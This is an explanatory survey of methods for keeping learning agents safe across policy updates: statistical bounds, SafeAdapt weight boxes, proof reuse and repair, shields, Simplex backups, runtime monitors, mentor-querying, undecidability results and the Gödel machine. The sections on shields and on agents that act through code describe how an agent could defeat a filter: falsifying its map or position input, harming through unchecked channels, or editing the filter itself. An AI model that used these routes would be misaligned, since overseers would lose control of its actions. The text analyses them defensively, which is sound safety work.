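Both offset methods record new runs after every update. Without them, each update can weaken the guarantee further. If each update moves the distribution of runs by at most 0.03 in total variation, ten updates can move it by 0.30, and the guarantee falls from 0.95 to 0.65. After 32 updates the guarantee is below zero and therefore useless.

The bound has to cover the case where every change makes the policy less safe in the same way, because the old recordings can't rule that case out. The policy may still be safe, since ten changes might cancel out or affect only something harmless, such as the car's choice of radio station.

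Keeping each update within 0.03 is also a strict requirement. If the old and new policies differ by at most ε in the probability of any set of actions at every step, and everything else follows the same rules, the distributions of whole n-step runs differ by at most nε. For a 60-step run, a total of 0.03 allows a difference of only 0.0005 per step. A policy that always takes the same action in a given situation can't change gradually in this sense, because replacing one action with another is a difference of 1. For such policies, a limit on how far behaviour moves is more useful.

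With new recordings after each update, the loss no longer accumulates. Each policy starts again from 0.95, and the next one is guaranteed at least 0.92. But the chance that all the margins are valid still falls with each update. If each of 20 updates has a 5% chance of an unrepresentative calibration set, the guaranteed chance that all 20 margins are valid is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The designers can raise this to 95% by allowing an error probability of 0.25% per update. This is a simple form of *error budget*, in which many decisions share one total probability of error. For 1,000 recordings and a target of 90%, it only requires taking the 955th smallest score instead of the 939th.

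Recording the runs is a larger burden. At 1,000 runs per update, 20 updates require 20,000 runs. An agent that changed its policy once a minute would need 1.44 million runs a day, and each minute's 1,000 runs would have to use that minute's policy.

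## Does a safety proof for an old policy carry over to a new one?

A safety proof doesn't automatically carry over when an agent changes its policy. But it often holds for a region of policies around the old one, and engineers can compute such a region before the agent retrains.

The delivery van drives in a crosswind with gusts w of at most 0.1. Its next position is x′ = kx + w, where k is smaller the harder the policy steers back towards the centre. The old policy had k = 0.8. The proof that the van stays between −1 and 1 works whenever k + 0.1 is at most 1, so it also covers any new policy with k from 0 to 0.9. It fails at k = 0.95, and that policy is unsafe, because fourteen gusts of 0.1 from the same side push a van from the centre out of its lane.

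The owner can therefore let the van retrain as long as k stays between 0 and 0.9. She doesn't need to record new runs after each update, which a guarantee based on samples would require. But a network has thousands of weights, and finding a safe region for all of them at once is harder.

### A safe region for a whole network

SafeAdapt, a method by Anisimov and colleagues, computes such a region for an agent that performs one task safely and must now learn another. It starts with a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of causing harm at the next step. On the pond, the rule could label a move towards an adjacent hole unsafe. A program applies the rule to every cell and lists the safety-critical cells and the safe moves in each. The engineer can write the rule without a full model of how the robot moves.

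Because the list includes safety-critical cells that the old policy never visits, policy-induced shift on the old task can't invalidate the check.

In each listed cell, the total probability of the safe actions must exceed the threshold given earlier, which is n/(n + 1) for n safe actions, or 2/3 for two. A lower total is inconclusive unless it is very low. For example, with two safe and two unsafe actions, a total below 1/3 shows that the policy is unsafe.

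SafeAdapt applies the strictest threshold to every cell. On the pond, c2 has two safe moves and the other safety-critical cells have three, so the total must exceed 3/4 everywhere.

A safe policy that gives safe actions too little total probability can still qualify if its probabilities are adjusted. SafeAdapt has a temperature setting that raises them all to the same power and rescales them to add up to 1. With a power above 1, the most likely action stays the same but its share increases. For example, a policy that gives 0.25 to the only safe action and 0.1875 to each of four unsafe ones falls short of the required 0.5. Raising these probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling them gives the safe action 0.51.

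SafeAdapt then gives each weight an interval centred on its old value. The intervals form a box with one dimension per weight, and SafeAdapt maximises the box's volume while requiring every combination of weights inside it to keep every total above the threshold. It checks this requirement using interval bound propagation, with ranges for the weights instead of the inputs.

For example, suppose the van's policy has two weights, p and q, and steers by u = −(p + q)x, with p = q = 0.1, so that k = 1 − p − q = 0.8. The van stays in its lane if p + q is at least 0.1. (The upper limit on p + q is too far away to matter here.) If p can fall by up to α and q by up to β, the proof holds only if 0.2 − α − β ≥ 0.1, so α + β can be at most 0.1. The area of the box is largest when α and β are both 0.05, which lets each weight range from 0.05 to 0.15.

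Training on the new task then proceeds as usual, except that after every step SafeAdapt resets any weight outside its interval to the nearest endpoint. For example, if a training step moves the van's weights to p = 0.02 and q = 0.12, SafeAdapt resets p to 0.05. The policy before the reset had k = 0.86 and would also have been safe, so although every policy in the box is safe, some safe policies lie outside it.

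Anisimov and colleagues prove that every policy in the box is safe on the old task, including the intermediate policies during training. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every safety-critical state has a safe action, that the old policy passes the threshold, and that the deployed agent always takes its most likely action.

### How much SafeAdapt preserves

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt by training agents to cross a four-by-four frozen lake, retraining them on a lake with holes in different places, and then returning them to the first lake. They compared SafeAdapt with plain fine-tuning, which doesn't restrict the weights, and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task, though a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh that penalty. The table gives averages over ten random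 seeds.

| Retraining method | Safety-critical cells still safe on old lake | Fully safe runs on old lake | Reached goal on old lake | Reached goal on new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

After plain fine-tuning, about seven in eight safety-critical cells were still safe, but only one run in ten was safe, because one unsafe cell on the agent's route is enough to cause a fall. The share of safe cells is therefore a poor measure of safety.

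With larger lakes, every run on the old lake was still safe after SafeAdapt, but none was after plain fine-tuning. On an eight-by-eight lake, though, SafeAdapt reached the new goal only 88% of the time, compared with 100% for the other methods.

The guarantee covers an agent's safety on the old task but not its performance. In a second game, agents collected apples and avoided poisoned ones. Agents retrained with SafeAdapt remained safe on the old task, but their reward on it fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after plain fine-tuning.

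The guarantee also does not cover the new task. The robot may fall into the new lake's holes during and after training, and the box may not contain any policy that reaches the new goal.

In the lake experiments, the network's input included a label for the current task, so the agent could behave differently on the two lakes. The guarantee for the old lake therefore depends on the agent receiving the right label when it returns there. Without labels, the agent would need one move in each cell that is both safe on the old lake and useful on the new one, and some cells might not have one.

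The assumption that the agent takes its most likely action also matters. If the safe actions have a total probability of 0.76, an agent that samples from its policy instead takes an unsafe action 24% of the time.

Labels that account for only the next step are a more serious limitation. On the pond, a robot can always step back from a hole, but a car that is still ten metres from a wall may already be going too fast to stop. An engineer could label every such state unsafe, but she would first have to identify them. Labelling actions unsafe if they carry any chance of harm can also rule out every action. If the robot sometimes slips sideways on the ice, every move from c2, which lies between two holes, could end in a hole. SafeAdapt then can't certify any policy.

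### Reusing parts of an old proof

Engineers can also let the network train freely and then check how much of the old proof still holds. Cheng and Yan developed this approach in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) for self-driving cars, whose networks need repeated fine-tuning as new situations arise.

A proof about a network often consists of a range of possible values for each layer. Suppose the van must never steer by more than 0.25 in one step and uses the small network from earlier, with output u = −0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂. The first part of the old proof is that h₁ and h₂ stay between 0 and 2 in the lane, and the second is that u is within ±0.2 for all such values. If retraining increases the size of both output weights from 0.1 to 0.12, the first part still holds and the second now gives a range of ±0.24, which is within the limit. If retraining also lets h₁ reach 2.05,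 the first part fails, but recalculating the output with the new range gives steering of at most 0.246, so the van still stays within the limit.

Each check involves only one or a few layers, so the checks can run in parallel. If a new range exceeds the stored one, the verifier propagates it through later layers until it fits inside a stored range. In the worst case, the range never fits, and the engineers have to verify the whole network again.

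Reuse often succeeds because the stored ranges are wider than necessary. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the old proof requires a neuron's value to stay below 12. When the range of inputs grows slightly, a quick calculation gives an upper bound of 12.4, which is over the limit, but an exact calculation gives 6.2, so the proof still holds.

When the range of inputs widens but the network stays the same, they also use a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is 100 and every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, outputs can move by at most 2. If the old outputs were between 1 and 8, the new ones are between −1 and 10. This argument doesn't work for a retrained network, because the old constant applies only to the old network.

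Cheng and Yan tested proof reuse on a one-tenth-scale car that used a camera to follow a track. They verified only the later layers of its network because the tools couldn't handle the rest. When the range of inputs grew, rechecking took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original verification time. When the network had also changed, it took 4.19% to 37.52%, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. These networks differed only by slight fine-tuning, and a larger change would probably leave less of the proof to reuse.

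### Using certificates to guide retraining

A proof is more likely to survive retraining if the training method takes it into account. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, store a certificate for each verified property, consisting of an interval for every neuron. They then modify retraining in three ways:

1. They generate a few inputs to which the property applies, label them with the old network's answers, and add them to the training data.
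2. They penalise the network when its neurons leave their intervals on such inputs.
3. They check the certificates and try to verify any broken property afresh. If that fails, they adjust the network to bring the neurons back within their intervals, widening the intervals where the property permits.

Any certificate that survives the last step is valid, but the method doesn't promise in advance that all of them will survive.

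The tests used networks that advise aircraft, classify images and predict incomes. The properties were avoiding forbidden advice, giving stable answers when an image changes slightly, and treating men and women equally. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

| Networks | Properties kept, ordinary retraining | Properties kept, guided retraining | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
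| Aircraft advice | 37 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| Colour photographs | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Incomes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 81.9% | 82.6% |

The extra training examples alone preserved every property except one for an aircraft network. Only that network needed the final adjustment, which reduced its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

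Guided retraining can reduce accuracy more when the developers still have some of the original data. With a fifth of that data, ordinary retraining on the photographs reached 46.8% accuracy and kept four of the 25 properties, while guided retraining reached 39.8% and kept all 25.

Pham and Sun also trained a network on the digits 0 and 1 and then retrained it four times, adding two digits each time. All 25 certificates still held, but they covered only images of 0 and 1. By the end the network recognised 64% of zeros, 78% of ones and over 95% of eights and nines, but none of the digits from 2 to 7. Anyone who relies on certificates therefore has to specify everything they want the network to retain.

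### Repairing a policy that fails verification

If a new policy fails verification, its owner may be able to repair the parts that fail and verify it again. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, do this for policies that divide the possible states into cells and assign one action to each cell. Their procedure, ReachECO, repeats four steps:

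1. Calculate which states the system could reach, one time step at a time, until an action could cause harm or lead to a state from which harm is unavoidable.
2. Look for a different action that keeps the system safe. If none exists, go back one time step and look for an earlier change.
3. Choose one action for each cell so that all the required changes fit together, staying close to the original policy.
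4. Resume the calculation from the first time step that the changes affect.

The search can handle the car that is going too fast to stop because it can go back several steps. It changes what the car does earlier, while braking would still work.

If ReachECO returns a policy, that policy is safe for the chosen number of steps, or indefinitely if the calculation stops finding new reachable states. The procedure always ends if the numbers of cells, actions and time steps are finite and the solver in step 3 finds a consistent choice whenever there is one. If the search also tries every action, it finds a repair whenever its approximate model of the system can certify one.

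ReachECO repaired five simulated cruise-control policies that had to avoid hitting the car in front. When it was given the states that made a crash unavoidable, it took about two seconds and changed about 8% of the policy. Without that information, and with full braking as its only repair, it took 19 seconds and changed about 13%. Repeatedly fine-tuning the same kind of policy on its failures took 25 seconds and changed about 97%.

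In another task, a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 sampled runs, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and this small change was enough to prove the repaired policy safe. The original policy may also have been safe, because the verifier overestimates which states are reachable. All the test systems had few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues say that handling larger systems is the most important remaining challenge.

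### Repairing a certificate when an obstacle appears

Sometimes an old policy needs a new proof because its surroundings have changed. The van's barrier certificate, B(x) = x² − 1, is positive outside the lane and negative inside it. If a parked car now blocks positions from 0.7 to 0.8, the certificate is still negative there, so it no longer separates safe positions from unsafe ones.

In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the new obstacle and leave the old policy and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they first keep the policy and recalculate only the last layer of the certificate network, which is fast because the conditions on that layer are linear. If this fails, they adjust the policy as well, and if that fails, they retrain both within the box.

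The border also needs a check, because two certificates that are each valid on their own side don't guarantee safety when the system crosses between them. The check ensures that the combined certificate can't become positive as the system enters or leaves the box.

The researchers added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated systems, and local repair restored a valid certificate every time. Retraining everything from scratch usually did not succeed within the two-hour limit. Where it did, local repair was 17.3 times as fast on average. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals.

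The size of the box strongly affected whether the repair worked and how long it took. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the repair failed when the box was 0.6 times its default size. At 0.8 times and at the default size, it took between 8 and 12 seconds. At 1.2 times it took 95 seconds and required changes to the policy, and at 1.4 times it required retraining within the box, which alone took about 400 seconds. A small box leaves little room to steer round the obstacle, while a large one contains more states for the new certificate to cover.

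### The limits of a certified region

An agent that keeps learning can change its policy more when the certified region is larger. But the region can be much smaller than the set of safe policies. In the van's two-weight policy, p = 0.3 and q = 0 gives k = 0.7, which is safer than the original 0.8, yet this policy lies outside the box. Loose bounds shrink the box further, especially in deep networks. Additional safety requirements also shrink it, because the policy must stay in the region where all of them hold.

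An agent can sometimes go further by moving within its box and then computing a new box around its new policy. If the van moves to p = q = 0.15, the next box lets each weight range from 0.05 to 0.25. From there it can move to p = 0.25 and q = 0.15, and the box around that point includes p = 0.3 and q = 0. But if training pushes the van towards p = q = 0.05, where k = 0.9, the new box has no width and learning stops. This approach gives an agent the most freedom when its policy has a large safety margin. Each box also needs a new certification.

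No sequence of boxes can cover a change of architecture, because each box limits the weights of one particular network.

Smaller changes to the architecture can preserve part of a proof. Pham and Sun added neurons to their image networks and let them receive signals from the old neurons but not send any back, so the new neurons couldn't affect the old ones and the old intervals remained meaningful. But the new neurons added possible answers, so the properties still needed checking. Even a small addition can prevent verification. Kresse and colleagues used another method to patch a conventional network for cruise control, but couldn't certify the result because the verifier didn't support the patched architecture.

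Conditions on behaviour carry over to a new architecture better than conditions on weights. With gusts of up to 0.1, the van stays in its lane if its steering alone would bring it within 0.9 of the centre from every position in the lane. This condition applies equally to a formula, a network or a search program. But the owner still has to prove that the new program meets it at every position, which can be as hard as verifying the program from scratch if its design is unfamiliar.

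## Can a fixed safeguard outside the policy make its rewriting harmless?

A fixed safeguard can make any policy change harmless, but only if its model of the world is right and the agent can't bypass or alter it. The safeguard is a filter that checks each action the policy proposes and either lets it through or replaces it with a safe one. A proof that filtered actions never lead to harm covers every policy, including policies that don't exist yet. SafeAdapt's proof, by comparison, covers only policies whose weights lie within one box.

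### Computing a shield

A *shield* is a filter that engineers compute from a model of the environment and a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes shields for rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen. The shield depends on the model, the rule, and what the agent observes and does, but not on how the agent learns.

Suppose the pond robot is on slippery ice. Each move may carry it in the direction it aims or to either side of that direction, and a move off the grid leaves it where it is. Engineers can find the set W of cells in which the robot can stay safe forever:

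1. Start with every cell that isn't a hole.
2. Remove any cell in which every move could carry the robot out of W.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more cells drop out.
4. In each remaining cell, allow only the moves whose possible outcomes all lie in W.

Only c2, which lies between two holes, drops out. Cell c3 isn't next to a hole, but three of its four moves could carry the robot into c2, so the shield allows only a move down. A one-step check would miss this danger.

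The old arrow in a2 points down, and a slip could now carry the robot into b2. The shield replaces that move with one to the left, against the edge of the grid. The safety proof does not depend on the policy. A robot that starts in W and makes only allowed moves stays in W, so it never enters a hole.

The robot can still reach the goal, because when it pushes against the edge in a2 it sometimes slips down to a3, and later slips can move it further along. But the shield also allows a policy that always aims up and never leaves the top row.

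In most of the paper's experiments, shielding also improved learning. The main drawback is that somebody has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

### Switching to a verified backup

The *Simplex architecture* needs only one verified controller. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes it as a switch that runs an unverified controller until a monitor predicts a loss of safety, then hands control to a certified backup.

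For the delivery van, the backup can be the old policy, u = −0.2x, which keeps the van in its lane in gusts of up to 0.2. The monitor accepts any command u that puts x + u between −0.8 and 0.8. A gust of up to 0.2 then can't push the van out of its lane, and the backup can take over from wherever the van ends up.

At x = 0.7, for example, the monitor lets a new policy steer right by 0.05. If the policy tries to steer right by 0.2, a gust could carry the van to 1.1, so the backup steers left by 0.14 instead. If engineers could prove the backup safe only within 0.5 of the centre, the monitor would have to confine every policy to that strip.

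Malaniya and colleagues use a similar switch to get an agent to a goal. At each step, their wrapper chooses between a learned policy and a fallback policy that provably reaches the goal and stays there. Under their assumptions, the combination also reaches the goal. The wrapper doesn't prevent safety violations along the way, so an owner who wants both safety and progress needs a guarantee for each.

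### Checking the model while the agent runs

Monitors derived from a formal proof can also detect when the model behind the proof no longer fits the environment. Fulton and Platzer developed this approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) and *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites both papers.

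The van's proof assumes that x′ − x − u, the part of its movement that steering doesn't explain, is at most 0.2 in either direction. A monitor can check this after every step. Suppose ice halves the effect of steering. At x = 0.8 the command is −0.16, but steering moves the van back by only 0.08. With a gust of 0.15, the unexplained movement is 0.23 and the monitor raises an alarm. With a gust of 0.1, it is 0.18, which is within the limit, so the monitor doesn't detect the ice.

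The van can't leave its lane without setting off the alarm, because the proof covers every step that passes the check. But the alarm may come too late. At x = 1, ice and a gust of 0.2 carry the van to 1.1, and the monitor detects the problem only as the van leaves its lane.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof for a filter needs four conditions besides a correct safety rule, and each can fail on the pond. The first is a correct model. If a hole opens at b3 and the shield's map is not updated, the shield still directs a robot in a3 to aim up, and a slip to the right drops the robot into the new hole.

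A safe action must also be available at every moment. If somebody sets the robot down in c2, the shield has no safe action to substitute.

Every action that matters has to pass through the filter. The pond shield checks only moves, so if the robot also carries a drill for measuring the ice, it could weaken a cell with it until the ice gave way, even though the shield had approved every move.

Finally, the agent must be unable to rewrite the filter or anything the filter relies on. Marking b2 as solid on the shield's map would defeat the shield. Changing the program that reports the robot's position would also defeat it, if the shield then applied the rules for a1, where every move is allowed, while the robot was in a2. A gate could refuse such edits, but the gate would then need protection too.

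### A shield that learned its model

Often nobody can write down a correct model, so engineers train one instead. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested a shield that uses a trained model on simulated people with diabetes. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals. The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

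They used eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, three types of diabetes and treatment, and three age groups. For each combination, they trained a policy on one patient and tested it on nine others, whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food.

One algorithm, PCPO, failed even on the training patients. The other seven met both targets in training: a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. On the new patients, none of the seven met either target on average, and their time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%.

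The shield pairs each of the policy's most likely insulin doses with every possible meal size and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair. It makes a pair less likely to be chosen if the forecast falls below 80 or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60, it blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates.

For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield raised time in range by 14.2 percentage points with PPO-Lag (to 93%) and 13.5 points with CPO (to 95%), two of the stronger algorithms. For the other two patient types, these algorithms gained between 4 and 8 points. PCPO gained at most 3 points in any group, because the shield can choose only among the policy's own proposals.

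A simpler shield with fixed rules reduced one danger by increasing another. These are the results for PPO-Lag on type 1 patients:

| | No shield | Fixed rules | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| Low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| High-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |

Kwon and colleagues also prove that if the forecast is too high by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most α, an action whose forecast stays above 80 keeps glucose above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. But the shield they tested only discourages risky actions, and it switches off between 60 and 80 to avoid overreacting to noise. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the improvement they found in their experiments.

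The bound must also hold for the forecasts the shield acts on. If ten doses are all dangerous and each has an independent 5% chance of being forecast as safe, the chance that at least one passes the shield is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A learned model also makes safety depend on the policy again, which shielding was meant to prevent. Kwon and colleagues trained their forecaster on data from an existing policy. A rewritten policy might propose combinations of doses and meals that are rare in those data, for which the forecasts could be much less accurate.

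### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A safeguard can instead stop the agent, or make it ask for help, whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a *mentor*, such as a human supervisor, what to do. The paper assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

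The agent follows its own policy only if the mentor has chosen the same action in an earlier situation within distance ε of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Under this rule, each unaided action adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe, whatever the policy is.

With L = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the added chance of catastrophe is at most 0.1% per action. If the policy departs from the mentor's choice 20 times, the total is at most 2%, but over 1,000 departures it could reach 63%. So the rule limits the added risk from each action under any policy, but keeping the total low requires a policy that learns to agree with the mentor.

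Such learning is not always possible. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. In their construction, the possible situations fall into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that asks in only a few sections has to guess in the rest, and the small risks from these guesses add up.

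If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the rate at which the agent asks for help and the added chance of catastrophe approach zero as the time horizon grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings and who also need to earn reward. Their average reward per step approaches the mentor's. The guarantee is weaker if the mentor is careless.

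The agent may also need an impractical amount of help. Over T steps, the bound on requests grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 3% of them when n = 1 and about 53% when n = 10. With n = 10, it would take about 10³³ steps for the bound to fall to 3%.

The agent must also see the full state and measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Experiments with CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past the moved coin, cast doubt on whether it could. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports that some sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better in CoinRun than asking for help at random. The detectors may miss a change as subtle as a small coin in a new place.

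Without a mentor, the agent can fall back on doing nothing or some other safe action. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves that a cautious algorithm can still learn when to act, so that its average regret approaches zero. The proof assumes that rewards change gradually between similar situations and that each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution. The second assumption excludes policy-induced shift, because the agent's actions can't affect which situations it meets later.

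### What happens to the policy behind the shield

A shield can hide how unsafe the policy has become. Suppose one policy proposes a dangerous move once in a thousand steps and its successor does so every other step. Behind a perfect shield, a robot running either policy never falls into a hole, so the owner sees no difference in accidents.

A defender of shielding can reply that the safety of the whole system is what matters. The owner can also detect the change in the policy by counting how often the shield intervenes. In the diabetes study, the forecasting shield was active on 17% to 34% of decisions, depending on the algorithm.

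The reply holds only if the shield is perfect. If the shield misses 1% of dangerous proposals, the first policy makes a dangerous move once in 100,000 steps and its successor once in 200. A policy that trains behind a shield may also not learn to avoid dangerous proposals, because it isn't penalised for them. SAILR, a method that Malaniya and colleagues describe, addresses this by penalising the learner when a backup policy has to replace its proposal.

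### Agents that act through language and code

Filters are hardest to build for agents that write text and run programs. The pond shield covers four moves in each of thirteen cells, and the van's monitor checks one number. A 20-character computer command has about 10³⁹ possible forms, and its effect depends on the machine, since a command that deletes a spare copy of a file on one computer might delete the only copy on another.

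No checker can decide correctly for every program whether it will ever delete a file, so a sound filter has to reject some harmless programs. The filter also has to account for delayed effects, because an agent can write a harmless-looking script that another program, which the filter doesn't monitor, runs a week later. If the filter runs on a computer the agent can control, the agent may be able to edit the filter.

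Plaut describes a simpler precaution, telling such agents to quit when a task looks risky. Bonagiri and colleagues tried this with 12 language models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, as judged by another language model. The experiment doesn't show whether a reminder about safety without the option to quit would have worked as well. The instruction works only as long as the model follows it, so it can't guarantee safety after the policy is rewritten.

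A more robust filter would check effects instead of text, for example by requiring approval for each file deletion and network connection. Like a shield, it could cover any program the agent might write, as long as no program could bypass it. But some harm passes through permitted channels. If the agent may send email, a filter can check the address and scan for passwords, but the harm may depend on what the message persuades the recipient to do, and no one has a verified model of that.

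## Can an agent prove that its own rewrites are safe?

An agent can prove that many particular rewrites are safe. But if its successors also approve changes by proof in the same formal system, it generally can't prove that everything they approve will be safe. This limit is specific to self-modification, but a more general one applies to every checker, including a filter on the programs that an agent writes.

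### No checker is right about every program

Suppose a company claims to have a checker that can take any program and correctly answer whether it will ever delete a customer's files. Take any program M and any input i, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M on i in a sandbox, where it can't touch the files.
2. If M finishes, delete the files.

The new program deletes the files if and only if M finishes on i, so the checker's answer would reveal whether M finishes on i. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question, the *halting problem*, for every M and i, so the company's claim must be false.

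*Rice's theorem* (1953) extends this result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. For example, a checker can easily tell whether a program contains a delete command. If nothing else can delete files, a checker that rejects every program with such a command is sound, but it also rejects harmless programs whose delete command never runs.

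Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. An owner could list every program that a given formal system can prove safe by generating all possible proofs in order of length. If the system proves only true statements, the list contains infinitely many programs and no unsafe ones, but it leaves out some safe programs.

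Let T be a *theory* (a set of axioms and rules of inference) strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. One of the missing programs searches for a contradiction in T and deletes the files if it finds one. If T is consistent, this program is safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so T can't prove that the program is safe.

### How much the theorem rules out

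Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should build AI systems from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve safety, instead of checking an arbitrary finished system. They point out that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so someone could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs of L bits. For 100 bits, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion inputs per second. Filtering each output, as a shield does, takes less computation.

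They also claim that if a system always halts, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and deletes files if M has finished by then. This program always halts, but it deletes files for some n exactly when M eventually finishes. Deciding whether it is safe for every n would therefore solve the halting problem.

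A system doesn't have to halt to be safe. The delivery van's policy can run forever, and its barrier certificate covers every step. Halting does, however, guarantee that a filter will have an output to examine. A language-model agent that runs in a loop may never produce a final answer, so Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the loop to stop after a fixed number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that considering only finite, halting systems moves the difficulty from checking one system to checking all of them. Exhaustive search can check any one finite system, though it may take impossibly long. But by Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950), no algorithm can certify a property across all finite systems, and an agent that rewrites itself may become any of them. This is correct for an unrestricted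 agent, but an owner needs a result only for the systems her agent can become, and a gate on its rewrites can limit those.

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule Φ that turns a program x into a new program Φ(x). The paper's main theorem about self-modification is that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether Φ(x) matches x in having or lacking a property P. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

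That conclusion is too strong. In the paper's example, P means that a program gives an answer for every input, and Φ produces a program that answers only the input 0. Anyone who knows that the current program has P therefore knows, without any calculation, that the next one lacks it. The undecidable question is whether the current program has P. With other rewrite rules, the result of the rewrite is undecidable even for agents known to be safe today, since a harmless agent might install an arbitrary program tomorrow. But this too only rules out a single procedure that works for all agents.

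A particular agent can keep changing and still have a lasting safety certificate. Suppose the van switches between k = 0.7 and k = 0.8 every day forever. One proof covers both versions, because every policy with k between 0 and 0.9 is safe in gusts of up to 0.1. The theorem also assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. This never happens if Φ installs a new program only if it passes a sound safety check and otherwise keeps the old one.

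Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI system to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor that can judge everything a general system might do must itself be a general system, and so needs a supervisor too. The regress is a serious problem if the supervisor has to work out for itself what a program will do. But if the agent has to supply a proof with each rewrite, the supervisor only has to check it, and a small, fixed program can do that even for proofs it could never have found.

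In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes this requirement for programs that inspect and modify themselves. Such programs have long been hard to verify because even the meaning of their code can change while they run. Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for an agent that demands a proof before each rewrite is the *Gödel machine*, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, presented as a general problem solver that can change any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary policy for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe:

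- the hardware, for example how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- the environment, including what the designers know about how it responds to the machine's outputs
- the rewards and costs, and the utility that the machine should maximise over its remaining life
- the machine's initial code, including the proof searcher and the axioms themselves

The last item isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.

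The searcher runs many small programs, called *proof techniques*, each of which tries to build a proof. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is smaller for longer programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique with P(w) ≥ 2^−i for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. Every technique that works therefore eventually gets enough time to finish, and the total search time is roughly 1/P(w) times the technique's own running time.

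This factor doesn't depend on how hard the theorem is, so Schmidhuber can call the search optimal in its order of complexity. But the factor can be enormous. If a technique consists of 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, then P(w) is 10⁻²⁰. If that technique needs 1,000 steps, finding it would take about 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber expects the machine to improve its own searcher, but the original searcher still has to find the first improvement.

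The machine rewrites itself when it proves a *target theorem*:

utility if it switches to the new program now > utility if it keeps running the old one.

Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 unit an hour. It finds a program that earns 2 units an hour but takes five hours to install, during which the machine earns nothing. Switching now would earn 95 × 2 = 190 units, compared with 100 for never switching. This comparison doesn't prove the target theorem, because the old program would keep searching and might find a better program.

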